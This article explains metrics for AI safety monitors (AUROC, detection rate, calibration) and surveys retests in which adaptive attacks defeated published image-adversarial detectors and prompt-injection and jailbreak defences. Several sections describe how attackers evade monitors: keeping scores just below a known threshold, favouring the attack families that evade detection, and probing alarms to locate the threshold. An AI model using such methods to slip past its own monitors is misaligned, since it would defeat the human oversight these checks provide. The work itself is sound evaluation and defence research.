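# Which performance metrics for AI safety monitors still mean something against an adaptive attacker

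## What do a monitor's scores measure, and what changes when the attacker adapts?

A safety monitor is a program that reads an AI system's inputs, outputs or actions and scores how suspicious each one looks. It raises an alarm when a score is high enough. Developers use monitors to catch jailbreaks (prompts that get a language model to produce content it would normally refuse) and to stop AI agents before they carry out harmful actions. Some monitors are language models that read the text. Others are small statistical models, called probes, that use the monitored model's internal activations. The usual metrics apply to all of them because they are calculated from only the scores and the true labels.

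The number is the monitor's *score* and the cut-off is its *threshold*. Operators usually set the threshold from harmless traffic alone. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) compares several jailbreak detectors using a common procedure, which is to run the detector on benign prompts, choose a tolerable false-alarm rate, and set the threshold at the matching percentile of the benign scores. For a false-alarm rate of 5%, the threshold is the 95th percentile, since one benign prompt in twenty scores above it.

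A monitor has two error-related rates at any given threshold. The false-alarm rate (FPR, for false positive rate) is the share of benign items that raise an alarm, and the detection rate (TPR, for true positive rate) is the share of attacks that do. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) calls the detection rate power, the statistician's term, and doctors call it sensitivity.

Papers also differ in whether an item is a prompt, a whole conversation or everything an agent does for one task, and the choice changes the numbers a good deal. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) gives the example of a monitor that has a 5% false-alarm rate per check and makes ten checks during one harmless task. If the checks are independent, about 40% of such tasks will set off at least one false alarm.

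### A worked example

For example, a monitor might handle 100,000 items, of which 1,000 are attacks. It has a false-alarm rate of 1%, and its developers measured a detection rate of 90% on a static test set, meaning attacks they collected without reference to this monitor. If the real attacks resemble the test set, the monitor flags 900 of them. It also flags 990 of the 99,000 benign items.

Now suppose the attackers learn something about the monitor and change what they send, and the detection rate drops to 10%.

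| | Before adaptation | After adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that raise an alarm | 900 | 100 |
| Attacks that pass unnoticed | 100 | 900 |
| False alarms | 990 | 990 |
| All alarms | 1,890 | 1,090 |

The operator sees only the alarms, not the attacks the monitor misses. A reviewer who checks every alarm will find 100 real attacks where there used to be 900, so the share of alarms that are real falls from nearly half to about one in eleven. But the results would look much the same in a quiet month with the same benign traffic, if attackers sent only 111 attacks and the monitor still caught 90% of them. The false-alarm rate, which the operator can keep measuring fairly easily, has not changed.

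### Curves, areas and probabilities

The 1% and the 90% are the rates at one threshold. Lowering the threshold raises each rate or leaves it unchanged. The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold. *Data, Numbers, and Geometry* (2026), a set of tutorials on machine learning, gives an example in which a very high threshold puts both rates at 0%, a very low one puts both at 100%, and one in between detects 31% of the target class with a false-alarm rate of 5.4%.

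AUROC is the area under this curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen benign item, with ties counting as half.

AUROC = P(attack score > benign score) + ½ · P(attack score = benign score)

Suppose three attacks score 9, 6 and 3, and four benign items score 6, 3, 2 and 1. That makes twelve pairs of one attack and one benign item. The attack has the higher score in nine pairs and ties in two. Each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is (9 + 1)/12, or about 0.83. Perfect separation gives 1 and random guessing gives 0.5.

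The area under the curve (AUROC) leaves out the threshold, which a monitor needs in practice. A high AUROC can therefore coexist with poor detection at the chosen threshold, even when the attacker isn't adapting to the monitor. In one of Gao's tests, on AI agents that had read injected instructions, a monitor reached an AUROC of 0.92 but detected none of the 38 cases with an unsafe attempt at a threshold set for 5% false alarms. Gao had wanted at least 40 such cases and labels the test too small. The curve can also be very steep in the range where the operator has to choose a threshold. In another test without an adaptive attacker, Tehabsim and colleagues saw detection of one family of jailbreaks jump from 11% to 100% as the false-alarm rate went from 5.4% to 7.6%.

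Some monitors express the score as a probability, for instance "70% likely to be an attack". Such a monitor has good *calibration* if its stated probabilities match how often attacks actually occur. If it is perfectly calibrated, 70% of the items it scores at 70% are attacks, and the same holds for every other probability it uses. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, give the example of a weather forecaster. On the days when a calibrated forecaster gives a 60% chance of rain, it rains 60% of the time. A model can be overconfident at one probability and underconfident at another. *CalArena* (2026), a benchmark of calibration methods, gives the example of a model that is overconfident when it states 0.6 (the true frequency is 0.5) and underconfident when it states 0.9 (the true frequency is 0.99).

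Gopalan and Hu stress that calibration alone does not make a predictor useful. In the worked example, a monitor that assigned every item a 1% probability of being an attack would be perfectly calibrated before and after the attackers adapted, but its identical scores would not distinguish any item from another. Gopalan and Hu also define calibration only relative to a particular distribution of items. Engineers use "calibrating a threshold" to mean choosing the cut-off from benign data, which is a separate operation that needs no probabilities.

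### Who chooses the items

Each of these figures is an average over some group of items. The false-alarm rate averages over benign items only, the detection rate over attacks only, and AUROC over pairs with one of each. Calibration depends on both groups and their proportions. Ordinary users produce the benign items, mostly without thinking about the monitor, and the attacker produces the attacks. Every metric that averages over attacks therefore depends on the attacker's choices, while the false-alarm rate usually does not.

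Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2017), in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, built this asymmetry into a formal model. In their spam-filter example, the attacker can change up to a fixed number of words in every spam message but cannot alter legitimate ones, so only the distribution of spam changes. They trained two kinds of classifier, which performed very similarly on unaltered mail. They then measured the area under the ROC curve for false-alarm rates up to 10% as they raised the number of words the attacker could change. The area fell to zero for every classifier at somewhere between 30 and 50 words.

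An attacker does not even need new attacks to bring the average down. Write *d*ᵢ for the detection rate on attack family *i*, and *w*ᵢ for that family's share of all attacks. Then

detection rate = Σ *w*ᵢ *d*ᵢ

For a fixed set of attacks, the monitor and its threshold determine the detection rates *d*ᵢ. Whoever builds a static test set chooses the weights *w*ᵢ, but in deployment the attacker chooses them. Suppose the 90% in the worked example came from ten families of equal size, nine with a detection rate of 98.9% and one with 10%. The average is correct for that test set, but if an attacker sends only the tenth family, the detection rate falls to the 10% in the "after" column. Inventing new families or varying the attacks within one would also change the *d*ᵢ.

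Real detection rates can be just as uneven. Tehabsim and colleagues tested MTK, a detector that reads a language model's internal states, on twelve families of published jailbreaks. On Llama-3, with a threshold set for 5% false alarms, the mean detection rate across families was 74%, but the rates for individual families ranged from 0.2% to 95.6%. The mean applies to an attacker who spreads attempts evenly over the twelve families. An attacker who learns which family evades the detector would probably concentrate on that one.

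A monitor can be built without learning from attacks, but its scores still depend on the unsafe examples used to test it. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (Chen, Kur and colleagues, 2026) describes detectors that model only safe data and flag whatever looks unusual, partly because new kinds of attack keep appearing. One of its methods has AUROCs between 0.76 and 0.94 on six language models, and each of those numbers compares safe items with one particular collection of unsafe ones.

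An attacker can sometimes change the false-alarm rate too. They may want more false alarms, so that the operator blocks legitimate users or stops trusting the monitor. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, calls attacks that disrupt other people's access to a system "availability breakdown". An attacker who can tamper with training data can also shift the scores of items that other people write. Anyone who claims that an attacker can't change the false-alarm rate has to rule out both cases.

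### Drift and adaptation

Benign traffic does change over time, sometimes by a lot. Tehabsim and colleagues set MTK's threshold for 5% false alarms on a curated set of instructions, then ran the detector on harmless prompts from real users. The false-alarm rate was between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the language model. Their study deliberately excludes adaptive attackers, so this is ordinary distribution shift, in which the items in use differ from those in the test for reasons unrelated to the monitor. An ordinary remedy worked. When they set the threshold on real-user prompts instead, the false-alarm rate on fresh prompts of the same kind was between 3.2% and 5.4%.

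The same remedy does not work against adaptation. A fresh sample of last month's attacks shows how attackers responded to last month's monitor, and if the operator retrains on that sample, attackers can adapt again. Adaptation differs from drift because it depends on the monitor. If the operator switched to a different monitor, users' habits would drift as before, but an adaptive attacker would change tactics. Biggio and colleagues note that the two call for different evaluations. Evaluations for drift measure how quickly a classifier recovers after the data change, while security evaluations have to find the attacks that matter before anyone deploys the classifier.

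Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that a few hundred random draws are often enough to estimate a system's average behaviour, but that no comparable method exists for the worst case. Their example is a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure, so the system looks the same as one that never fails. Those odds don't apply to an attacker, who searches for the failure deliberately.

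### What the attacker knows

How far the detection rate can fall depends on what the attacker can do. A *threat model* states what the attacker knows, may change and may observe, and what resources they have. Carlini and colleagues regard it as part of the defence, because without one a claim of security is often either impossible to refute or trivially false. For example, the claim "this monitor detects 90% of attacks" is false if attackers may do anything, including switching the monitor off, and no experiment can refute it if the developers may dismiss each counterexample as not the sort of attack they had in mind.

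Knowledge is the part of the threat model that testers vary most. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, who studied detectors of manipulated images, worked with three levels:

- The *unaware* attacker targets the unprotected system and has no idea that a monitor exists.
- The attacker who is *aware of the type* knows what kind of monitor is in place and how its developers trained it, but has neither the trained monitor nor the exact training data.
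- The *fully informed* attacker has all of this and the monitor's parameters too. For a monitor that raises alarms, that includes the threshold.

A static test set comes close to the unaware level, so the 90% in the worked example applies to attackers who do not know the monitor is there. Carlini and Wagner used this level as a first filter, because a detector that fails against unaware attackers will also fail against better-informed ones. All ten detectors they examined failed against attackers who targeted them. Passing the first filter proves very little, and Carlini and colleagues later called it "an absolute bare-minimum". They add that Carlini and Wagner regret not making this explicit in the 2017 paper, and they ask researchers not to cite that paper in support of testing against unaware attackers.

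NIST also classifies attacks by the attacker's knowledge, into white-box attacks (full knowledge), black-box attacks (minimal knowledge or none) and a range of gray-box attacks in between. But a black-box attacker may still know that a monitor exists, send it items and see which ones get through. A threat model should therefore state separately what the attacker can observe.

Security testers normally assume that the attacker knows the design. The rule goes back to the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs in 1883, and Carlini and colleagues apply it to machine learning, arguing that a defender cannot reasonably count on keeping the algorithm secret. There is also a logical reason for the rule. Giving an attacker more knowledge can only add options, so it cannot raise the *worst-case detection rate*, which is the lowest detection rate that any attack allowed by the threat model can produce. If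 a tester could establish this rate for a fully informed attacker, it would be a lower bound for every less informed attacker with the same means, whereas a rate measured against unaware attackers sets no lower bound for stronger ones.

NIST says that white-box attacks rest on very strong assumptions and that black-box attacks are the most practical, so a monitor's worst-case score against a fully informed attacker may be well below its score against most real attackers. Operators may reasonably want an evaluation to count what they keep secret. Carlini and colleagues allow this if the defender can easily replace a leaked secret and an attacker cannot extract it by querying the system. Randomness generated anew for each input can qualify. A monitor's threshold meets the first condition, since changing it takes seconds, but it is doubtful that it meets the second wherever attackers can see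 which of their items raised an alarm, because each response narrows down where the threshold lies.

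## How have published detection rates fared when attackers adapted?

Researchers have retested published detectors against adaptive attackers since at least 2017, first with images and later with language models. Detection rates usually fell sharply, often to almost zero.

The early retests concerned *adversarial examples*, images altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels them. An attacker can fool any classifier by altering an image enough, so testers either cap the size of the change, called the *distortion*, or report how much distortion the attacker needed.

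### Ten detectors of altered images

Carlini and Wagner took their ten detectors from the first seven papers to propose any. Two were neural networks trained on examples to recognise altered images. On pictures of handwritten digits, these two caught 98.5% and 98% of attacks when the attacker didn't know a detector was in use. An attacker who knew everything about the detectors evaded both every time, and needed only 10% to 13% more distortion than with no detector. Keeping the trained detector secret made little difference, since an attacker who knew only its type still succeeded 98% of the time.

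Some published rates fell before anyone adapted, because the original tests had used weak attacks. One detector, which reads the classifier's internal layers, caught 99% of attacks from two simple methods. Carlini and Wagner then used a stronger method that still took no account of the detector. The best version of the detector they could train caught 81% of those attacks, with a false-alarm rate of 28%. Another detector relied on the border pixels of digit images, which are almost always zero in the originals but usually not in altered digits. The detector stopped working on colour photographs, where this difference disappeared.

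One detector switches off random parts of a network and measures how much the network's answers vary. Against an attacker unaware of it, the detector caught 75% of altered images of digits and 95% of altered photographs. When Carlini and Wagner first attacked it with full knowledge of how it worked, it still caught 60%. After working out why the attack had gone badly, they tried again and evaded it 98% of the time. If they had stopped after the first attempt, they would have reported 60% as the result of an adaptive test. The *search gap* is the difference between the lowest detection rate that testers find and the true worst-case rate, and the first attempt left a gap of at least 58 percentage points. Testers normally can't tell how large this gap is, because they don't know the true worst case.

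Carlini and Wagner considered this the only detector they had not completely broken. The attacker had to change colour photographs about five times as much as before, but people still could not see the changes.

Seven of the ten detectors were rebuilt from scratch because their developers had not released code. A faulty copy could make a detector look worse than it was, but several copies reproduced high detection rates on simple attacks, so copying errors are unlikely to explain the overall result.

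### When developers ran adaptive tests themselves

An obvious remedy was for developers to attack their own defences before publishing, but this helped less than one might expect. According to *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020), hardly any proposed defences came with an adaptive test in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020.

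Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. All nine were said to withstand fully informed attackers, but none had a proof. Most are designed to keep a classifier accurate on altered images instead of raising an alarm, so the usual measure is accuracy under attack. The new attacks cut this accuracy to between 0% and 9% for six of the defences and to 55% for a seventh.

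The original tests of all seven defences were flawed in a similar way. Standard attacks on neural networks follow the gradient, which indicates how a small change to the input would affect the classifier's error. These defences left the attacks no useful gradient to follow, so the tests missed altered images that would have fooled the classifier.

Two years later, Tramèr and colleagues took thirteen defences from major conferences and got past all of them. Nearly all the developers had run their own adaptive tests, but many had reused an attack adapted to an earlier defence without working out what the new defence required. Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques, and their attacks were generally simpler than the developers' own.

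Several of the thirteen were detectors, so their results are the most comparable to a monitor's detection rate. The paper introducing one of them reported that it caught 71.4% of attacks. A first adaptive attack reduced that to 17% or 10%, depending on the configuration, and a second reduced it to 0%. At the threshold used, the detector flagged ordinary images more often than it flagged images from the second attack.

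Another detector held up better. Tramèr and colleagues thought its developers had done everything right, and at first expected it to withstand their attacks. At a 5% false-alarm rate, their attacks still cut its accuracy under attack from 30% to 11% in one version and from 55% to 37% in the other. Searching longer and restarting more often lowered accuracy by only one more percentage point. They took this as a sign that they were close to the true minimum, but accepted that only a proof could confirm it.

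Developers rarely disputed these results. Tramèr and colleagues contacted all thirteen teams, and the twelve that replied confirmed the findings. Athalye and colleagues record two reservations. One team had never meant its detector as a defence, and another thought its method might do better against an attacker without full details of the process.

### Checklists and standard attacks

Carlini and colleagues turned the common mistakes into a checklist in 2019. Much of it consists of consistency checks on the attack itself:

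- Allowing more distortion should increase the attacker's success, and with unlimited distortion the attack should eventually always succeed.
- An adaptive attack should do better than one that ignores the defence.
- Doubling the length of the search should no longer change the result.

If any of these fails, the attack is probably faulty and the measured robustness too high. Tramèr and colleagues found an example among the thirteen defences they examined. The developers' adaptive attack had left a classifier with about 57% accuracy, only slightly below the 63% left by an attack that ignored the defence. A corrected attack reduced accuracy to 43.9%, almost the same as the classifier's 42.5% without the added defence.

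The checklist can reveal a bad test, but a test can pass it and still be bad. Carlini and colleagues call its items neither necessary nor sufficient. They expect that some useless defences would pass every item, and note that some of the strongest defences known at the time did not.

A standard suite of attacks would make results easier to compare, but it can miss weaknesses that tailored attacks find. The best known suite for images is AutoAttack, a fixed set of automated attacks that testers can run without tuning. It had covered four of the thirteen defences, and against two of those it succeeded only partly, while Tramèr and colleagues' tailored attacks succeeded completely. They add that testers cannot apply AutoAttack directly to detectors, which rules it out for most monitors. They also argue against trusting any fixed suite, because for every attack someone can build a weak defence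 that stops that particular attack. Once developers know the suite, they can fit their defences to it, as they can with any static test set.

### Twelve defences for language models

Much of this practice disappeared when the field moved on to language models. The new defences targeted jailbreaks and *prompt injections*, which are instructions an attacker hides in material an AI system will read, such as an email or a web page. Developers mostly tested these defences on published collections of attack prompts, or with general-purpose attack programs they had not adapted to the defence.

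Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, retested twelve published defences against adaptive attacks. Three of the defences add wording to the model's prompt, three retrain the model on examples of attacks, four are stand-alone detectors, and two rely on a check that is meant to stay secret from the attacker. Most of the developers had reported attack success rates close to zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve. For MetaSecAlign, a retrained model, the success rate rose from a published 2% to 96%.

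The four stand-alone detectors are the defenses most like monitors. Nasr and colleagues placed each in front of several language models and ran 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI agent does office tasks while reading text that may contain injections. In the table of results, "ordinary tasks" is the share of AgentDojo's legitimate tasks the agent completed, and the "fixed attack" is a standard template that comes with the benchmark.

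| Detector | Ordinary tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Fixed attack succeeds, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive attack succeeds, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive attack succeeds, GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 75% |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 56% |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 49% |

An attack counts as successful only if it gets past the detector and the model then carries out the injected task. A success rate of 71% therefore means the attacker got past PIGuard in at least 71% of scenarios.

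PromptGuard and Model Armor barely reduced the success of the fixed attack, so adaptation explains little of their poor results in the table. The effect of adaptation is clearest for PIGuard, which stopped the fixed attack completely on Gemini 2.5 Pro but failed against most adaptive ones. It still did best of the four after adaptation, but the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks with PIGuard as without it. Nasr and colleagues doubt that its remaining advantage would survive if someone tuned it to an acceptable false-alarm rate.

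The fixed attack never succeeded on GPT-5 Mini, with or without a detector. A developer who tested a detector only on that model could report 0% attack success without learning anything about the detector.

The adaptive search could also try up to 800 times per scenario and needed only one success, whereas the fixed attack is a single template. Some of the increase therefore comes from repeated attempts. Results for MELON, one of the two defences with a hidden check, give a rough idea of how much. On Llama 3.3, the fixed attack succeeded in 23% of scenarios. The adaptive search succeeded in 76% without being told how the defence worked, and in 95% with full details.

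### Automated search and people

Nasr and colleagues also held a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Twenty-nine scenarios appeared in both the contest and the automated tests. The automated search succeeded in 69% of them, while the contest participants collectively succeeded in all 29.

This comparison is a little unfair to the search, because it sets one run per scenario against the combined efforts of many people. Of the three participants who attempted all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75%, slightly more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. Nasr and colleagues think several independent runs would have improved the search's results considerably.

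Even so, a tester who relied on this search alone would have counted nearly a third of the language-model scenarios as safe, and human attackers succeeded in all of those without knowing whether a defence was present. On images, automated attacks had long been better than people at finding adversarial examples, so a well-designed program gave a reasonable idea of the worst case.

Most of the attackers' individual attempts failed. In the MELON scenario, between 0.0% and 2.4% of submissions worked, depending on the model. Averaging over submissions would have made the defence look excellent.

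### Did the testers choose weak defences?

None of these studies took a random sample, so "ten out of ten" and "thirteen out of thirteen" don't estimate the probability that a new monitor will fail. Still, there is little sign that the testers picked easy targets. Athalye and colleagues came closest to a complete sample, covering every paper accepted at one conference that claimed robustness to fully informed attackers without a proof. Tramèr and colleagues chose accepted papers that each illustrated a different idea, and published the results for every defence they selected. But retests that break a defence are probably easier to publish than those that don't, which would bias the record as a whole.

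Nasr and colleagues aimed to cover a range of well-known defenses, but they left out systems such as CaMeL, which plan an agent's actions before it reads any untrusted text so that an injection cannot change the plan. They excluded this group because the attack was bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios, and they note that such systems can do fewer kinds of task. Their results therefore don't apply to it. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) sets out a protocol for testing CaMeL and similar designs against attackers who know the security policy, and states in advance what result would count against these designs.

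*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) retests several published defences with attackers who know them. It describes this as a harder test than the developers had set, not as a correction of their papers. That seems fair to developers who had claimed only to stop known attacks, but it is too generous to those who had claimed robustness in general.

The assumptions about the attacker's resources are more open to dispute. Nasr and colleagues assume plenty of computing power, and say they wanted to know whether a defence works, not how hard it is to break. They argue that a defence is not secure if a cluster of ordinary hardware can overcome it in a day. An operator whose attackers give up after a few tries may reasonably also want to know how much effort an attack takes. The search needed little effort in practice, with successful attacks taking a median of 13 to 110 queries, depending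 on the model and defence. The assumption that the search had access to each detector's confidence score is more questionable, because an operator can often hide that score.

Nasr and colleagues concede that detectors are easy to deploy and still stop some unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks. Their figures support this for PIGuard, against which the fixed attack succeeded in at most 1% of scenarios on any model, but give little support for PromptGuard. A detection rate on a static test set can therefore be useful to an operator with good reason to expect such attackers.

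### Retests and claims in 2026

Other teams have since found the same pattern, though the size of the effect varies. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Zhan and colleagues in which adaptive attacks defeated all eight published defences against prompt injection, with success rates above 50%. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports a smaller effect. On one small model, the best attack's success rate, averaged over the defences, rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. On another, it rose by 11.5 percentage points.

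PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign were among the defences in that retest, and adaptive attacks against the strongest group succeeded up to 50% of the time. Nasr and colleagues had reached between 49% and 96% against the same three. The two teams used different models and different attackers, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference comes from the strength of the attack. But the success rate of an adaptive attack clearly depends on who designed it, and a low rate may only mean that the tester's search for attacks was weak.

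Some developers now limit their claims accordingly. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* reports that an adaptive attack on one of its detectors succeeded on 98% of 50 harmful requests with one language model and 94% with another. The detector flagged none of these attacks. Its developers claim only that their method detects new unsafe inputs from people who are not trying to evade it.

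By contrast, *RAISED* (2026), which presents a defence against prompt injection, reports that its developers' adaptive attack program made no progress against most combinations of model and defence. The developers did not report this as robustness, because the program had received no signal to learn from. Athalye and colleagues had found much the same failure in image defences eight years earlier, but this time the developers caught it themselves.

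By contrast, *SelfGrader* (2026) reports a 0% success rate for an attack that its developers adapted to their own guardrail. The guardrail may well be strong, but a 0% rate from one attack method could also mean that the search for a successful attack stalled. The result would be more convincing if outside attackers had also failed with other methods.

Many evaluations still include no adaptive attacker. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) audited detectors that search an agent's records for signs of an attack. Only one of the works it audited had tested an adaptive attacker, and the audit did not test one either.

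### What held up better

In the 2018 retest, Athalye and colleagues could not refute the claims for two of the nine defences. Both used *adversarial training*, in which developers train a classifier on attacks as well as ordinary images. The stronger defence generated new attacks throughout training, each chosen to cause as much error as possible. It kept 47% accuracy under attack, though that figure applies only to small image changes of the kind used in training. The other kept 15%, close to the 16% its developers had claimed.

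Adding further defences to adversarial training sometimes made models less robust. One combination had a published accuracy of 80% under attack, but Athalye and colleagues reduced it to 30%, well below adversarial training alone. Nasr and colleagues tested three language models retrained on a fixed collection of attacks and found that the training did not protect them. They think that only training against continually optimised attacks has a good record, though the evidence for that record comes from work on images.

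Simple checks in ordinary program code have also done well on narrow tasks. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an attack program that learned from its failures over hundreds of rounds while trying to extract secrets from a model. The paper reports more than 20,000 attacks on nine set-ups, and every set-up that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter that checked the model's answers before the user saw them let nothing through in 15,000 attacks. But the developers of such a filter know in advance what must not get out, which isn't the case for a monitor that looks for harmful intentions.

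Newer language models seem harder to attack even without a separate monitor. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), Gemini 4 Argon was the most robust model, resisting 87% of attacks when the attacker had 150 queries and 66% at the full query budget. A year earlier, the search by Nasr and colleagues had succeeded against an undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro in every scenario. The tests differ too much to show how large the improvement is. The 2026 study also found earlier adaptive attacks hard to compare with its own because few researchers had released runnable versions.

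## Does AUROC mean anything against an attacker who knows the threshold?

A monitor can have a near-perfect AUROC of 0.98 and still miss every attack from someone who knows its threshold. Papers that introduce monitors often lead with AUROC, while adaptive retests usually count how many attacks get through at one setting of the defence.

### Attacks just below the threshold

If an operator accepts a 1% false-alarm rate, the threshold is the 99th percentile of benign scores. An attacker who knows this can rewrite each attack until it scores at the 98.5th percentile. Each attack then scores higher than 98.5% of benign items, which gives an AUROC of 0.985, but the detection rate is zero because no attack reaches the threshold.

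In the earlier worked example, with 99,000 benign items and 1,000 attacks, each attack would outscore 97,515 benign items. The monitor would raise 990 alarms, all false.

A stricter limit on false alarms makes the mismatch between AUROC and detection worse. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, every attack can score at the 99.8th percentile of harmless items and go undetected, while the AUROC is 0.998. *Is AUC the best measure for practical comparison of anomaly detectors?* (Škvára, Pevný and Šmídl, 2023) reports that antivirus experts tolerate even fewer false alarms, at most about one in 10,000 harmless items.

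Real attackers may well produce scores like these. Someone who only needs to avoid the alarm has little reason to push the score far below the threshold, especially if each further change makes the attack less useful. Remeasuring AUROC on adaptive attacks therefore doesn't solve the problem. If the attacker stops searching as soon as an attack gets through, many scores could end up just below the threshold, and the new AUROC could still look excellent.

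### An average over thresholds nobody uses

Write D(*u*) for the detection rate at false-alarm rate *u*. Since AUROC is the area under the ROC curve,

AUROC = ∫₀¹ D(*u*) d*u*

AUROC is the unweighted average of a monitor's detection rate over all false-alarm rates from 0% to 100%. The range up to 1% contributes at most 0.01 to the total, so a monitor that detected nothing there could still have an AUROC of 0.99.

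Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) made this objection in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, about tests for whether an example was in a model's training data. They point out that false-alarm rates above 50% supply more than half of the AUROC, although a test with that many false alarms is useless in practice. One simple test they examined was right 60% of the time on an even mix of training examples and other examples. But it did no better than chance at any false-alarm rate below 20%, and at a rate of 0.1% it identified none of the training examples.

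AUROC can even rank two methods in the opposite order from their detection rates at a low false-alarm rate. *LeakBoost* (Taub, Grabovski and colleagues, 2026) compared tests of the same kind on 10,000 training examples and 10,000 others. With one image classifier, an existing test had an AUROC of 0.675 and the paper's own method had 0.653. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the existing test detected 1.6% of the training examples and the paper's method detected 30.5%, about 19 times as many.

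*The clinical meaning of the area under a receiver operating characteristic curve* repeats a related criticism of AUROC from medical statistics, that doctors don't see patients in pairs, one ill and one healthy, and then have to say which is which. The same criticism applies to monitors, which have to decide about each item separately.

### What a high AUROC guarantees

On a fixed set of attacks, AUROC does set a minimum for the detection rate. Let *A* be the AUROC, *a* the false-alarm rate and *d* the detection rate at the same threshold. The monitor misses a share 1 − *d* of the attacks, and these score at or below the threshold. A share *a* of the benign items score above it. In any pair made up of a missed attack and a false alarm, the benign item therefore has the higher score, and the pair adds nothing to the AUROC. Such pairs are a share (1 − *d*)*a* of all pairs, so

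1 − *A* ≥ (1 − *d*)*a*

and therefore

*d* ≥ 1 − (1 − *A*)/*a*

When the right-hand side is negative, the guarantee is zero. Sameni (2025), in *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves*, derives an equivalent limit from the shape of the curve and shows that it is tight, meaning some ROC curve reaches it exactly. The table gives the guaranteed detection rate for several combinations.

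| AUROC | 0.1% false alarms | 1% false alarms | 5% false alarms | 10% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 0% | 90% | 98% | 99% |
| 0.995 | 0% | 50% | 90% | 95% |
| 0.99 | 0% | 0% | 80% | 90% |
| 0.95 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% |

Most monitors score above this minimum AUROC on ordinary test sets, because reaching it takes an unusual ROC curve that stays flat up to the operator's false-alarm rate and then jumps to 100% detection. But an attacker who keeps attacks just below the threshold produces almost exactly that curve.

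The inequality also shows that AUROC may barely change when detection collapses. In the earlier example, attackers adapted and the detection rate fell from 90% to 10% at a false-alarm rate of 1%. The AUROC could have been as high as 0.999 before they adapted and 0.991 afterward.

A low AUROC is more informative than a high one. Sameni's upper limit on the detection rate *d* is *A*/(1 − *a*), where *A* is the AUROC and *a* is the false-alarm rate. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, a monitor with an AUROC of 0.7 can therefore detect at most about 71% of the attacks used to measure its AUROC. A developer can safely reject a monitor for those attacks because its AUROC is low, but needs more evidence than a high AUROC to approve one.

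### Why the guarantee lapses

The inequality relates AUROC to the detection rate, and both are averages over the same attacks. Suppose a monitor has an AUROC of 0.995 on a test set, which guarantees at least 50% detection at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Half of the attacks might score above every benign item while the other half score just below the threshold. An attacker who finds out which attacks get through will send only those. On those attacks, the AUROC is 0.99 and the detection rate is zero.

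The inequality still holds for the attacks now arriving, because an AUROC of 0.99 guarantees nothing at this setting. But the operator knows only the test set's AUROC of 0.995, which no longer describes the attacks in use. New attacks could score even lower.

AUROC can change a great deal between test collections even when no attacker adapts. Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, trained a detector based on the language model DeBERTa. On held-out prompts from the collections used in training, its AUROC was 0.986 and it detected 74% of attacks at a false-alarm rate of 1%. On a separate prompt-injection benchmark, its AUROC was 0.815 and its detection rate was 10%. The benign prompts also differed, so the change in attacks doesn't account for the whole drop.

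Extending the guarantee to an adaptive attacker would require proving a minimum AUROC that holds for every attack in the threat model. The total variation distance between attacks and benign items limits how high that minimum can be.

### An audit of activation monitors

Gao's 2026 audit measured how much AUROC and detection can differ in practice, both for activation probes and for monitors that combine a probe with information from the text.

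One combined monitor, which had to recognise requests in which a lot was at stake for someone, had an AUROC of 0.957. It detected 64% of those requests at a threshold meant to keep false alarms below 5%. Gao had only 69 benign items to set the threshold with and wanted 95% confidence that the limit would hold, so the threshold was stricter than necessary, and the false-alarm rate on the test was 0.66%. At a true 5%, the monitor would probably have detected more. At 0.66%, the inequality guarantees no minimum detection rate unless the AUROC is above 0.993, so a detection rate of 64% is consistent with an AUROC of 0.957.

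A monitor that used only the words of the request had an AUROC of 0.940 in the same test and detected 38% at its own 5% setting. Adding the activations raised AUROC by less than 0.02 but raised the detection rate by 26 percentage points. A reader who saw only the two AUROCs could easily have thought the activations were hardly worth adding.

In the agent test mentioned earlier, a monitor had an AUROC of 0.92 but caught none of 38 unsafe cases. The AUROC compares individual runs, while a case consists of up to ten attempts at the same task. The monitor catches a case if any of its unsafe attempts sets off an alarm, and a false alarm on any safe attempt counts against the monitor. If the attempts were independent, limiting false alarms to 5% of cases with ten safe attempts would allow them on only about 0.5% of attempts. So the threshold had to be much stricter than a 5% limit on single runs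 would require.

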